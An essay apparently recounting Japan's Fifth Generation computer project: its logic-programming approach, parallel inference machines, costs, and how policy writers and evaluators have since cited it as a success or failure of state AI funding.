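# Japan's Fifth Generation computer project as a warning about state AI programmes

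## What the project promised, built and cost

The Fifth Generation Computer Systems project was a research programme that Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) funded from 1982 to 1993. Its engineers set out to build a computer with about a thousand processors working in parallel, which would draw conclusions from stored knowledge by logical inference and serve as a base for artificial intelligence. They built working machines, but no market for them followed, and people who argue about government AI programmes now cite the project as a warning. Whether it supports that warning depends partly on its aims, the speeds of its machines and its cost, which retellings often get wrong.

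### Aims and organisation

The name comes from counting computers by their components: vacuum tubes made the first generation, transistors the second, integrated circuits the third and densely packed chips the fourth. All of them used the basic design named after the mathematician John von Neumann, in which a processor carries out stored instructions one at a time. Until the 1970s Japanese firms built such machines by following American and British leads. By 1979 they had largely caught up, and MITI had to reconsider the purpose of a national computer project. According to the official history reproduced in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993), a report from the US Navy's research office in Tokyo, MITI and its advisers were discussing a move from catching up to risky, leading research that would count as a contribution to world science.

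MITI gave the planning to the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a semi-public body, whose committee and subcommittees met well over a hundred times between 1979 and 1981. They considered five technologies, including high-performance workstations and supercomputers for scientific calculation, before settling on inference. MITI put scientific supercomputers into a separate eight-year project. Gaines complained in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, written early in both projects, that much of the press coverage lumped the two together. In October 1981 the planners presented their proposal to foreign researchers at a conference in Tokyo, which caused alarm and prompted rival programmes abroad. In April 1982 MITI and the computer manufacturers founded the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to run the project.

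The Israeli computer scientist Ehud Shapiro, who visited ICOT in 1982, gave two motives for the project in a trip report published the next year. One was to help Japan become a leader in the computer industry. The other was to refute the accusation that Japan exploited foreign knowledge and contributed none of its own, so ICOT would do original research and share the results internationally. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), defending the project in *Japan's technology policy*, hold that industrial competitiveness was never the goal. That seems too strong. In its interim report, *第5世代の電子計算機に関する調査研究中間成果報告* (JIPDEC, 1980), the planning committee asked what kind of computer ought to be in practical use in the 1990s. Basic research may well have come first, but the planners had usable machines in mind from the start.

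The promises also varied widely in precision. In a 1982 passage quoted by Gaines, Tohru Moto-oka, the Tokyo University professor who chaired ICOT's main committee, wrote that the intelligence of the new systems would improve "to match that of a human being". Nobody attached a test to that claim. The formal goal was narrower and testable: a prototype with a thousand processing elements, running at between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second (LIPS).

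The ten-year plan had three stages: three years for basic technologies, four for subsystems and three for the complete prototype. It left room for adjustment. According to ICOT's own *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, the researchers drew up each stage's detailed plan at the end of the previous stage, and the budget depended on results. MITI also had to negotiate the money with the Ministry of Finance every year. Partway through the last stage, MITI added a fourth year for evaluation and improvement, so the project lasted eleven years. A two-year follow-on project then moved the software to ordinary computers, and ICOT closed its research centre in March 1995.

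ICOT was small, starting with about 40 researchers on loan from industry. By fiscal 1991 it had 90, and another 500 people were working on subcontracts inside the companies, according to Uchida (1994) in *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project*. The loans were temporary by design, and firms normally took their researchers back within four or five years.

### Logic programming, and what the project gave up

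ICOT chose logic programming as the link between the parallel hardware and the AI applications. In logic programming, the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer derives answers from them. The best-known logic programming language, Prolog, came from Europe. Kowalski recalls in *The Early Years of Logic Programming* that Alain Colmerauer and Philippe Roussel developed it in the summer of 1972, and that the early work grew out of contacts between Marseilles and Edinburgh.

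A small family will do as an example. Here are four facts and one rule in Prolog:

```
parent(hana, kenji).
parent(hana, mari).
parent(kenji, yui).
parent(mari, taro).

grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The first line means that Hana is a parent of Kenji. The rule means that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and that Y is a parent of Z. Now suppose a user asks for Hana's grandchildren, by typing `grandparent(hana, Who)`. Prolog proceeds like this:

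1. The query matches the left side of the rule, with X = hana. Two things remain to be shown: `parent(hana, Y)` and `parent(Y, Who)`.
2. `parent(hana, Y)` matches the first fact, so Y = kenji.
3. `parent(kenji, Who)` matches the third fact, so Who = yui. That is one answer.
4. To find more, Prolog goes back to step 2, drops Kenji and takes the second fact, so Y = mari.
5. `parent(mari, Who)` matches the fourth fact, so Who = taro.

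Each of these matching steps is roughly one logical inference. A workstation of the early 1980s could perform about 100,000 inferences per second, enough to answer this query some 20,000 times. The programmer never wrote any instructions for the search. The same five lines also answer the reverse question of who Taro's grandparents are.

This is awkward to do on a parallel machine, even though different processors could follow different branches. If one processor works on the first half of the rule and another on the second, they share the unknown Y. Whenever the first goes back and changes Y, the second has to undo whatever it did with the old value. Giving every branch its own copy avoids this, but the number of copies multiplies with each choice. Koichi Furukawa of Keio University, who wrote the technical part of the official history in Kahaner's report, called Prolog's lack of concurrency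 the one serious problem inherent to the language.

The solution was a family of languages in which the computer commits to its choice of rule. Every rule has a guard, a test that must succeed before the rule applies. The computer checks the guards of all the matching rules, picks one rule whose guard holds, and permanently discards the others. Other processors can then rely on any value it passes on, because it never withdraws one. Keith Clark and Steve Gregory had designed an early language of this type in Britain, and Shapiro invented another, Concurrent Prolog, during the 1982 visit. Kazunori Ueda at ICOT simplified the idea into Guarded Horn Clauses, which became the core of KL1, the language for all the project's later machines.

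The family example shows the drawback once its facts are rewritten as guarded rules. Hana has two children, so two rules match `parent(hana, Y)`, and the computer commits to one. If it takes Kenji, the query returns only Yui, and if it takes Mari, only Taro. Without the last fact, Mari has no child, and a computer that commits to Mari reports failure even though Hana still has a grandchild. A failed search of these facts in plain Prolog means that nothing in them supports the statement, but in a committed-choice language it may only mean that the computer took the wrong branch.

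Programmers could still get every answer by coding the search themselves, but logic programming was supposed to spare them that work. Furukawa nonetheless considered Guarded Horn Clauses the most important achievement behind the project's success, because one language now let the hardware and software teams work separately. Takashi Chikayama of ICOT wrote in *Parallel Basic Software* (1994) that giving up Prolog's automatic search allowed better control of parallel execution, but made KL1 a lower-level language than Prolog, and that ICOT had to extend a separate theorem prover to compensate.

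### The machines and how fast they ran

The first products were single-user workstations called Personal Sequential Inference machines, or PSI. Van Roy (1993) gives their history in *1983–1993: The Wonder Years of Sequential Prolog Implementation*. The PSI-I began running in December 1983. Its main advantage was less its speed than its 80 megabytes of memory, a huge amount at the time. The PSI-II followed in 1986 and the PSI-III in 1990. The manufacturers shipped more than 800 machines across the three models, though most of the PSI-IIs went to ICOT itself.

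In its final stage, the project built its main hardware, five models of parallel inference machine, each with a different internal design. The plan had called for a prototype with a thousand processors. *Outline of 5 modules of PIM* specifies 512 processors for the largest model, PIM/p, 256 each for PIM/m and PIM/c, and 16 each for the other two. The project therefore reached a thousand processors only in total, with 1,056 across the five machines.

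ICOT's leaflet *What is PIM?* gives a speed of 300,000 to 600,000 steps per second for each processor in the two main models, running a tiny program that joins lists. It gives about 250 million for a full PIM/p, which looks like the speed of one processor multiplied by 512. *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project*, by the American computer scientists Feigenbaum and Shrobe (1993), reports a measured speed of 150 million LIPS (logical inferences per second), which is the safer figure to use.

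| System | Million LIPS (approx.) |
|---|---|
| Typical workstation, early 1980s | 0.1 |
| One processor of a PIM/p or PIM/m | 0.3–0.6 |
| Parallel inference machine, measured | 150 |
| Full PIM/p, ICOT's estimate | 250 |
| The project's target | 100–1,000 |
| One ordinary DEC Alpha workstation running KL1 | 3.7 |

The project met its numerical target, near the bottom of a range whose top was ten times its bottom. Furukawa expected a large cabinet of processors to reach the top figure, one billion, by about 2000.

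The last row of the table shows the problem. A Prolog machine gains speed from hardware that ordinary processors lack, such as extra bits on every piece of data that mark it as a number, a list or a still unknown value. Van Roy reports careful measurements of that gain on two machines from outside Japan: a factor of 1.6 for one built by Siemens and 1.7 for one from Berkeley. In the official history's trend, the speed of the project's sequential processors quadrupled every three years, which is about 59% a year. At that pace a lead of 60 or 70% lasts roughly a year, so a small research programme had to keep renewing it against commercial chips that the whole computer market was paying to improve.

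Compilers, the programs that translate a language into machine instructions, closed the rest of the gap. On a scale where a 1977 Prolog system scores 1, the PSI-II averaged 16 over five test programs, while an experimental compiler called Parma, running on an ordinary MIPS processor, averaged 140. The MIPS chip had a faster clock (25 megahertz against 6.45), but Parma still did more than twice as much per clock cycle. Van Roy cautions that the test programs were small and indicate only trends. Even so, the PSI-III was two to three times as fast as the PSI-II, which would put it between 32 and 48 on this scale, well behind Parma.

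Probably the most telling evidence came from ICOT's follow-on project. Chikayama's group wrote a new version of KL1, called KLIC, that translated programs into the standard language C and used no special hardware. Uchida reports 2 million LIPS on a Sun workstation and 3.7 million on the DEC machine, so a single commercial processor matched several of ICOT's. The group then moved KLIC's single-processor core onto the PIM/p itself. On average it performed about as well as the original version, which engineers had tuned to the machine's special circuits. Chikayama had not expected this, but notes that the comparison slightly favoured KLIC, because only the original carried the overhead of being ready for parallel work.

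The project's choice of parallel computing proved sounder than its choice of special processors. ICOT reports that its theorem prover ran 220 times faster on 256 processors than on one, close to the ideal 256-fold speedup. Theorem proving is hard to divide among processors because nobody can predict which branches of the search will grow.

### Software and applications

On top of KL1, ICOT wrote an operating system for the parallel machines (PIMOS), a database system for irregular data such as dictionaries and gene sequences (Kappa), and a language for describing complex knowledge (Quixote). Its theorem prover, MGTP, later settled some open problems in the algebra of quasigroups. The roughly 20 parallel applications included programs for chip design, protein sequence alignment and legal reasoning. One legal reasoning program, HELIC-II, took the facts of a criminal case and used the penal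 code and past cases to work out the possible judgments.

None of this went into regular use. Feigenbaum and Shrobe describe the applications as demonstrations only, and they blame the manufacturers' disenchantment on the lack of useful applications and the reliance on a language outside the mainstream. Chikayama, who worked on the project, lists similar obstacles. The machines were experimental, and ICOT had given little thought to their cost. Existing software would not run on them because KL1 was their only high-level language, and the operating system was unlike any that users knew.

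ICOT did keep the promise to share, giving its software away from August 1992. By late 1994 more than 2,100 people had copied over 12,000 files. But the major programs ran only on a parallel inference machine, which almost nobody outside the project had. The follow-on project existed largely to fix that.

### What it cost

The official history and Uchida's budget table between them cover every year.

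| Stage | Fiscal years | Billion yen (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–84 | 8 |
| Intermediate | 1985–88 | 22 |
| Final, as planned | 1989–91 | 21 |
| Final, extra year | 1992 | 3.6 |
| Follow-on | 1993–94 | 2.6 |

The first four rows add up to about ¥54 billion, and *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the total as ¥54.15 billion. The other common figure, a little under ¥57 billion, usually comes from *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research* (Odagiri, Nakamura and Shibuya, 1997). The follow-on years almost certainly explain the difference, since adding them to Ishikawa's total gives ¥56.75 billion.

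Dollar figures vary more, because the yen roughly doubled in value while the project ran. Ishikawa converts at 130 yen to the dollar and gets $417 million, which matches the "$400 million" of most press accounts. At the 1982 rate of nearly 250 yen, the same sum would be about $220 million. The popular history page *Japan's Billion Dollar Bet on AI* says MITI announced "hundreds of billions of yen", but the project's ¥54 billion would equal a billion dollars only at 54 yen to the dollar, and the yen has never been that strong. A Japanese radio programme, InterFM's *8月20日（木）放送のテーマ：「生成AIの日本の歴史」* (2026), put spending in the 1980s at ¥10 to 15 billion a year. The speaker had taken part in the project from Carnegie Mellon University, but that is more than the budgets allow. They averaged ¥4.9 billion a year over eleven years and peaked at ¥7.2 billion in fiscal 1991 (the figure of 7.2 *million*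 yen found online is an error).

These figures cover only MITI's money, not anything the companies spent themselves. Even so, the scale was modest. Japan's electronics and communications equipment industry spent about ¥2,150 billion on research and development in 1990, and the project's budget in its best-funded year was a third of one percent of that. IBM alone spent about ¥370 billion in 1982. At that rate, it would have spent the project's entire eleven-year budget in under eight weeks, though IBM was funding work on everything from disk drives to mainframes, while ICOT had a single line of research.

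## Who cites the project today, and for what lesson

On 5 June 1992 the *New York Times* reported from Tokyo that the Fifth Generation project was "fizzling to a close". Watkins reproduces much of the article in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. The article said that the project had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. Americans were then debating whether their government should help American companies compete, and the article drew two lessons for that debate.

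One lesson drawn from the project was that even the highly regarded MITI "can make mistakes in predicting what technologies will be important in the future". The other was that Japan's ability to stay the course had "turned into a liability". The project's approach had "seemed a wise choice in 1982", but the computer industry had since gone in another direction. The two lessons point to different policies. If officials cannot foresee which technologies will matter, they should probably not bet on them. But a government that could change course could still make such a bet if the original choice was reasonable and the mistake was sticking to it.

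The article also made two points that later writers took up. It said that one benefit of the project was that it had trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers in advanced computer science. It also reported that some American computer scientists privately admitted that colleagues had perhaps overstated the Japanese threat to get more research money from their own government. Thierer and Haaland quote this passage in a paper discussed below.

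People close to the project criticised its hardware. Shapiro (1992) reports that most speakers at ICOT's evaluation workshop in Tokyo in June 1992 thought the hardware would matter less in the long run than the software, and that some called the heavy spending on hardware a mistake. So by the end of that month, before ICOT had put any programs online, people had already drawn all the main lessons the project is now cited for.

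### The American case against industrial policy

The most combative use of the project is Adam Thierer's *‘Japan Inc.’ and Other Tales of Industrial Policy Apocalypse* (2021), published by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University in Virginia. Thierer wrote it soon after the US Senate passed a $250 billion industrial policy bill meant to counter China. He recalls the American panic about Japan in the 1980s, when members of Congress smashed Japanese electronics with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. He lists books that reflected the panic, including *The Fifth Generation* (1983) by Edward Feigenbaum, who later evaluated the project, and Pamela McCorduck. Thierer calls the project a "bad bet" by MITI and pairs it with Japan's analogue high-definition television, which digital television made obsolete. He ends by warning against fear-mongering about China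 and against trusting anyone's forecasts of which economies and technologies will win.

Later that year Thierer and Haaland (2021), in *Does the United States Need a More Targeted Industrial Policy for High Tech?*, applied the story directly to AI. A commission set up by Congress had just asked for $40 billion in new federal AI investment and expected hundreds of billions more later. Thierer and Haaland wanted the government to fund basic research and run prize competitions instead, and to let the market choose firms and products. They wrote that the project raised fears that Japan would pull ahead in AI, but American companies such as Sun and Intel then surpassed its machines.

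These two accounts get some details wrong. Both confuse the project with MITI's separate supercomputer project, and both describe MITI shutting down the Fifth Generation project after ten years, when it ran a year longer than planned. Thierer's essay also describes the whole $400 million as spending on software, which leaves out the hardware.

A more serious difficulty is that the project only partly fits the argument. Thierer and Haaland support their general verdict on Japan with work by the economists Marcus Noland and Howard Pack, who found that MITI-era support went mostly to declining industries with political influence. That is good evidence against protecting old industries, but it has little bearing on the Fifth Generation project, where MITI backed a young field in which Japan had no declining industry to protect. Thierer and Haaland also prefer basic research to applied, and much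 of ICOT's work was basic. The project supports their argument because MITI picked one technology out of several and paid for it for a decade.

### Retellings in Asia

Japan's education and science ministry, MEXT, cites the project without treating it as a warning. Its 2024 white paper on science and technology has a chapter on AI, which appeared in June of that year as *我が国におけるＡＩ関連研究開発の取組* (2024) and in English as *AI R&D in Japan*. In two sentences, the ministry credits the project with bringing about the second AI boom and training many people in universities and companies, then adds that people recognised the limits of practical application and the boom ended. The chapter then describes the government's current support for AI, including subsidised computing for companies that build large models. In this context, the project appears as an early part of a national tradition. The ministry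 does not consider whether the training was worth the money, or whether the same researchers would have learned as much elsewhere.

Hideto Tomabechi, the former participant who spoke on InterFM in August 2026, is much more critical. Tomabechi argued that Japanese budgets go to things people can see, so hardware becomes an end in itself, and that mathematics should come first, then algorithms, then whatever hardware the algorithms need. Tomabechi's main example is the Warren Abstract Machine, a design for an imaginary processor suited to Prolog. Software can imitate such a processor on any real computer, just as the language Java runs on a "virtual machine". ICOT and the manufacturers built physical machines to do the job faster, which in Tomabechi's view turned a software problem into a hardware problem.

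Tomabechi's criticism is partly fair. The speeds of ordinary workstations and good compilers support the complaint about special processors. But the planners started with logic programming and designed the hardware around it, which is roughly the order Tomabechi recommends, rather than starting with a machine and then looking for a use. The project lacked applications that somebody needed.

Tomabechi also thinks ICOT should have used LISP, the standard language of American AI research. Prolog handles first-order logic, which makes statements about things, such as "Hana is a parent of Kenji". Higher-order logic can also make statements about relations themselves, such as "every rule about parents applies to guardians too". Tomabechi holds that human thought is naturally higher-order and that LISP can express it. Even if that is right, LISP would not have solved the hardware problem. American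 companies built special LISP machines in the same years, and ordinary workstations overtook those as well.

Tomabechi's lesson for the present is that people who use the phrase "domestic AI", which is popular in Japanese policy, should specify whether they mean the chips, the operating system, the AI model or all of these, because assembling the machine in Japan does not make the technology Japanese.

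Newspapers elsewhere in Asia treat the project as a business failure or as the start of a decline. In January 2024 the South Korean newspaper The Asia Business Daily called it a textbook case of why "building an ecosystem" matters more than being ahead. By its account, MITI bet on parallel computers because it expected single processors to reach their limits, but single processors kept improving and engineers did not want to learn to program hundreds of processors at once. The newspaper adds that parallel computing has since succeeded in data centres and in the graphics processors that run AI, so MITI may have been right too early.

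It also claims, contrary to the project's record, that the machine could not outperform a single Intel processor. A parallel inference machine ran the logic programs ICOT designed it for about forty times as fast as an ordinary DEC workstation, even though each of its processors was slower.

刘, 潘 and 严 give a different explanation in *从“先驱”到“跟不上步伐”,日本反思AI落后*, a 2025 article in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* about why Japan has fallen behind in AI. They blame the labour of entering knowledge by hand and the difficulty of managing so large a project, and they report that Japanese AI research then stagnated for a long time. The order of events is right, but it does not show that the project caused the stagnation.

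The English-language magazine Tokyo Weekender gives a kinder account, part of which is headed "Task Failed Successfully". It lists 382 patents, 2,371 technical reports and memoranda, and about 100 free software packages, though these counts do not show how many of the patents or reports anyone used. The magazine also criticises the staffing arrangement, under which graduates first joined a partner company, which lent them to ICOT about six months later. It thinks this held back the young researchers who might have contributed most.

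### Five lessons, most of them from 1992

Sorted by lesson, the texts look like this.

| Lesson | Who drew it in June 1992 | Who has drawn it since |
|---|---|---|
| Governments pick the wrong technology | The New York Times | Mercatus Center; Thierer and Haaland; The Asia Business Daily |
| Long, fixed plans cannot adapt | The New York Times | None of the seven later texts makes it the main point |
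| Special hardware is a poor bet | Workshop speakers, in Shapiro's report | Tomabechi, on InterFM |
| Foreign alarm exaggerates a rival's programme | American scientists, in the New York Times | Mercatus Center; Thierer and Haaland |
| The return comes in people and knowledge | The New York Times | MEXT; Tokyo Weekender |

Each writer's omissions are fairly predictable. Thierer and Haaland quote the Times on MITI's mistakes and on the exaggerated threat, but do not mention the engineers. MEXT mentions the people trained, but not whether MITI chose badly. Hardly anyone now makes the point about keeping to the original plan, though it is arguably the most useful one for somebody designing a new programme. It suits neither camp especially well, because making it means accepting both that the original choice was defensible and that the result was a failure.

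The training lesson has better evidence behind it than a newspaper's rough estimate. In *ICOT Evaluation Report*, Tick (1992), an American computer scientist who had worked alongside ICOT's staff, described the training of a generation of computer scientists as a "side effect" of the project. Tick also noted that ICOT gave its researchers channels of communication that other Japanese research groups lacked in the early 1980s. Tick was a sympathetic insider, but the report describes a way the project could have changed how people worked.

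Thierer treats foreign alarm about the project as a mistake that Americans should not repeat with China. Tomabechi counts it among the project's real effects, because fear of Japan led the United States and Europe to start large AI programmes of their own. Both can be right, since an exaggerated threat can still bring funding to good research, as the scientists who spoke to the Times seem to have understood.

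Some of these texts share a source, so they should not be counted as independent judgements. Thierer and Haaland cite the 1992 Times article. The Asia Business Daily does not, but its account includes four details from that article: the $400 million figure, the research institute in Texas, the American plan for intelligent tanks, and a wry remark by ICOT's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, about critics who first called the project reckless and then complained that it had missed its goals. The Korean newspaper says the US government founded the Texas institute, whereas the Times says a group of American companies did. It also calls the project secret, although its planners had presented it to foreign researchers at a conference before it began. At least part of the project's present reputation therefore rests on one newspaper report, written in the week when disappointment was at its height.

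### Arguments about a CERN for AI or a state AGI programme

Two current proposals seem to invite comparison with the project. One is a "CERN for AI", a publicly funded laboratory shared by several countries and modelled on the European particle physics centre near Geneva. The other is a state programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Either would put a lot of public money into a single AI effort, so one might expect opponents to cite the Fifth Generation project often.

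There is little sign that supporters or critics of either proposal cite the project. None of the seven later texts in the table and the discussion above argues for or against either one. Web searches for proposals or critiques that rely on the project found none, and turned up mostly writing on industrial policy and histories of AI. The searches were not a full-text check of a fixed set of proposals, so they cannot rule out a passing mention, but they do count against the idea that the project is a standard example in this debate. Supporters seem to take their precedents from physics, as the name "CERN for AI" and the frequent comparison of an AGI programme to the Manhattan Project suggest.

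None of the seven texts uses the project to argue against a shared international laboratory. The closest are Thierer and Haaland's answer to the $40 billion proposal, which concerned federal spending on AI in general, and Tomabechi's remarks on domestic AI. Anyone who wants to make that argument will find little help in the existing literature.

### Did MITI give the software away because nobody wanted it?

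Thierer writes in his Mercatus Center essay that MITI spent its money on software that it ended up "giving away freely because no one wanted it". The Times had reported that the industry did not want the technology and that the government was now offering the software to anyone, "even foreigners". But in the text that Watkins reproduces, the Times does not connect the two with a "because". Thierer and Haaland, writing later in the same year, also leave out the "because".

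The best evidence that failure did not prompt the free release dates from ten years earlier. Shapiro's report on the 1982 visit listed the international sharing of results as an aim, and Shapiro (1992) calls the free distribution consistent with it. Shapiro supported the project and in 1992 wanted MITI to keep ICOT open, but in 1982 there was not yet any failure to excuse. In Kahaner's report, an official of JIPDEC, the planning body, similarly says that from the start MITI appealed to foreign research institutes to take part, and that it published interim results at international symposia.

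ICOT explained the release in the same terms. It said its software was at "a basic stage of research and development" and ought to reach researchers everywhere, so it removed all restrictions on use. The release covered programs whose copyright belonged to ICOT, not the government. An institute in ICOT's position would naturally give this explanation, and the lack of commercial interest may well have made the decision easier for MITI, since manufacturers who expected to make money from the programs would have had a reason to object. Even so, weak demand would only have helped make the release possible, and the stated purpose was older.

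"No one wanted it" is also too strong. ICOT opened its server to foreign users a month before opening it to users in Japan, and ICOT (1993) reported that more than 500 people had connected within six months. Copying a file takes little effort, though, and many of them may only have been curious.

Using the programs was much harder, because most of them needed ICOT's own machines. ICOT (1992) listed 71 programs, of which 36 were in KL1 and 19 in ESP, the language of the project's workstations. ICOT offered substitutes that ran on ordinary Unix workstations. ESP programs needed only slight changes to run on the ESP substitute, but the KL1 substitute could run only small programs or parts of large ones, and ICOT conceded that it was mainly suitable for learning the language.

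Tech Monitor, citing the *Washington Post*, predicted in 1992 that the software would be of little value unless somebody paid to convert it for commercial machines. The speakers at the evaluation workshop agreed that its dependence on ICOT's own machines had reduced its impact, and Shapiro warned that it would "simply die" without further support from ICOT.

MITI did pay, through the follow-on project. A volunteer packaged KLIC, the portable version of KL1, for the free operating system Debian (2001), six years after ICOT's research centre had closed. Much of the rest fared as Shapiro had feared. In 1995 ICOT handed its collection to another Japanese institute, AITEC, whose *ICOT Free Software* page now offers the programs mainly to show what the project's researchers wrote, with a warning that some no longer run on any current machine.

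## Whether evaluators and historians call it a failure

Evaluators and historians mostly agree about what happened in the Fifth Generation project but disagree about which standards to judge it by. They have used four tests: whether ICOT met its technical targets, whether anyone used the results commercially, whether the project produced good research and trained researchers, and whether it changed how governments organise research. Almost all of them rate the project poorly on commercial use. Their verdicts on the other three tests range from mixed to very favourable, though many of the favourable ones come from people with a stake in the project.

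### The official evaluation

The official evaluation, *第五世代コンピュータ・プロジェクト最終評価報告書* ("final evaluation report"), is dated 30 March 1993, the last week of the project. A working group of a committee for promoting basic computer technology wrote it. The group assessed how far ICOT had achieved each of the original research themes, then looked at the experimental applications.

The committee was most enthusiastic about how quickly people could write parallel programs. ICOT finished the first version of its operating system, about 44,000 lines, roughly half a year after the experimental machine was ready. A program that simulates electronic circuits took about three person-months to write, which the committee put at less than a tenth of the usual effort, and it ran 166 times faster on 256 processors than on one. These figures are impressive if they hold up, but the committee was comparing ICOT's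 work with conventional parallel programming in general, not with another team's version of the same simulator, so its estimate of the effort saved is more an expert's impression than a measurement.

On research and training, the committee said contacts with foreign researchers grew from individual visits into regular workshops and then joint projects with shared tools. It quoted Gilles Kahn of INRIA, the French national computing institute, who said that before the project Europeans could see Japanese technology but not the faces of the researchers behind it. The committee concluded that ICOT had set an example for Japan's national projects.

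It did not apply the commercial test. It explained that ICOT built the applications to try out the technology, and conceded that many problems remained before anyone could build full practical systems.

Popular accounts, usually citing Odagiri and colleagues, charge the committee with a strong bias towards justifying the project. The charge looks fair. This was a committee for promoting the technology it was evaluating, and its interim report of June 1992 had recommended the follow-on project that MITI then funded. Its final report is also generous in ways that a reader can check:

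- The committee quoted only the bottom of the target range for speed, 100 million inferences per second, and so could say that ICOT had far exceeded it.
- The plan called for a "knowledge base machine", meaning hardware for storing and searching large bodies of knowledge. The committee counted this as achieved because the parallel inference machines had a file system.
- In its overall assessment, the committee wrote that speed rose almost in proportion to the number of processors, up to about a thousand. Its own technical chapter supports this only up to 512, the size of the largest machine.

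The committee did report one clear miss. ICOT never built the "intelligent interface" included in the original themes, which was meant to handle speech and images as well as written language. Its researchers found that a computer needs an enormous stock of organised background knowledge before it can treat speech or pictures as meaningful information, and from the middle stage they concentrated on written language and ways of representing knowledge. The interface was a substantial part of what the planners had promised, and arguably the part ordinary users would have noticed most.

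Yuji Yamadori, an official of the planning body JIPDEC, was more restrained than the committee. He wrote in an article the same month, which Kahaner reproduces, that the project had achieved its objectives "to a certain extent".

### The invited evaluators and the project's director

ICOT also invited foreign computer scientists to evaluate the project at its workshop in June 1992, and several wrote reports. Most were already close to the work. Tick had spent a year at ICOT on an American government grant, and Shapiro had invented one of the languages that ICOT built on. *A Report on My Visit to FGCS'92* says its writer had admired the project's vision "for a number of years". *Report on FGCS Project* praises ICOT for sticking to a single approach and mentions that its writer had done the same at ECRC, a Munich research centre run jointly by European computer makers.

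The evaluators' praise counts for less than their reservations. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, credited ICOT with showing that logic could serve as one framework for designing both machines and software. Shapiro thought the project had achieved its goals but had less international impact than its supporters had hoped. The evaluator from ECRC wanted to see more application work before feeling fully optimistic about the project's influence, a view close to that of the project's critics.

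Philip Treleaven of University College London, who advised the European Commission on industrial policy, judged the project mainly by its effect on policy. He called it a "major success" in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* (1992). According to the report, European companies and universities had little contact with each other, and almost none across borders, before ICOT's planners presented their proposal at a conference in 1981. Government delegations came home convinced that Japan had a better way to organise industrial research, and their governments set up joint programmes of their own.

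That may well be true, but it is little help in judging whether the project worked. The delegations were reacting to a plan, before ICOT existed. A project that later collapsed completely could have had the same effect.

Treleaven also argued that in 1982 there was no alternative to logic, since neural networks were "a good seven years away". This is too strong if it means that MITI had no choice, because the planners had considered other kinds of computer before settling on inference. Treleaven also noticed that replacing "logic" with "neural networks" throughout the Fifth Generation plan would have made it almost identical to the plan for MITI's next computer project, Real World Computing. Treleaven meant this as a compliment to the original plan, but it could equally suggest that MITI had changed the technology and kept the habit of organising a whole programme around one approach.

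Kazuhiro Fuchi, who directed ICOT's research, did not regard the project as a failure. In the *Preface* to the 1992 evaluations, Uchida and Fuchi described the prototype as a way "to objectively evaluate these newly developed technologies", which makes it a research instrument rather than a forerunner of a product. They acknowledged that many of the technical problems had been hard to solve, but pointed to the rapid growth of research on logic programming and knowledge processing. Fuchi's keynote speech that June, listed in ICOT's *FGCS'92 Conference Report*, was titled "Launching the New Era". He meant the end of the project to be a beginning, so it is fair to judge the project by whether others then took up the technology.

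### Feigenbaum and Shrobe on commercial use

Feigenbaum and Shrobe asked whether the project had failed in a 1993 survey of its machines, software and applications, and of the manufacturers' attitude. They found that the machines' speed fell within the planned range and called KL1 an excellent system for logic programming on parallel machines. They concluded that ICOT succeeded technically but failed commercially, as it had only demonstrations to offer and manufacturers were losing interest.

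Feigenbaum was an odd person to deliver this verdict. Garvey (2018) recounts in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* that Feigenbaum praised the project and called for more international collaboration in an invited speech in Tokyo in 1981. Back in the United States, Feigenbaum toured computer science departments at personal expense to warn of the Japanese threat, then made the case in the 1983 book with McCorduck.

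It is hard to say which way this history would bias the survey. Feigenbaum had told Americans to fear the project, which gave him a reason to find it impressive, and the survey does praise the engineering. He had also built a career on expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by drawing on a large store of that person's knowledge, so he would naturally look for useful applications and be disappointed by a project that put so much effort into languages and machines. Still, the main findings do not depend on his judgement. Chikayama wrote much the same from inside ICOT, and the official committee agreed that practical systems were still some way off.

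Tech Monitor reported in 1992 that most participating firms had built only one-off prototypes and put none into production. This description fits the parallel machines better than the earlier workstations, which the manufacturers shipped in the hundreds.

### What the economists found

The economists Nakamura and Shibuya rejected the commercial test because they held that competitiveness was never the goal. They instead judged the project by its effect on academic research, the knowledge that spread to other countries, and whether public money had paid for work that firms would not fund because they could not keep the benefits to themselves. They concluded that the project had fulfilled its primary objective.

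A 1996 paper claimed that most government-funded research declines once the money stops, but that this project had made its offshoots independent of public funding. The paper came out about a year after ICOT closed, which was too early to know whether the offshoots would last. The portable version of KL1 did last, but much of the other software did not.

A year later the same two economists, now writing with Odagiri, were more guarded. They took the project as a test case for whether a consortium of government and industry is a good way to do basic research. The usual argument for such a consortium is that each firm brings something the others lack, but Odagiri and colleagues thought this mattered less at ICOT than in earlier Japanese consortia such as the VLSI Association, which worked on chips. ICOT's advantage was that it borrowed staff for a temporary institute, which was an effective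 way to bring Japanese researchers together because they seldom changed employers.

They thought the project's most important benefit was that it helped knowledge spread. But they doubted that it could be a model for later projects, as the official committee had called it. They studied only one case, so their paper cannot show what the same researchers and money would have produced under a different arrangement.

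*通商産業省のコンピュータプロジェクトの政策効果* (Nakamura, Watanabe and Ouchi, 2000), a Japanese conference paper, is the nearest thing to a measurement of what the firms gained. It compares 24 large electrical and electronics firms between 1982 and 1999. Six of them had joined three MITI computer projects: the Fifth Generation project, the supercomputer project and Real World Computing. The paper estimates that a 10% increase in research spending went with about 14% more patent applications at those six firms and about 10% more at the other 18.

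Nakamura, Watanabe and Ouchi then looked at the six firms' sales. For three firms, they found a statistically significant link between sales and the technology the projects had built up. The link was strongest for a firm trying to break into large computers and weakest for the market leader, presumably because the leader had less to learn. It also weakened over time, though they inferred this from a formula in which a firm benefits less from the projects as its own technology grows, rather than measuring it each year. They advised the government to be more careful in setting up new joint projects, since a policy that worked in the past might not work again.

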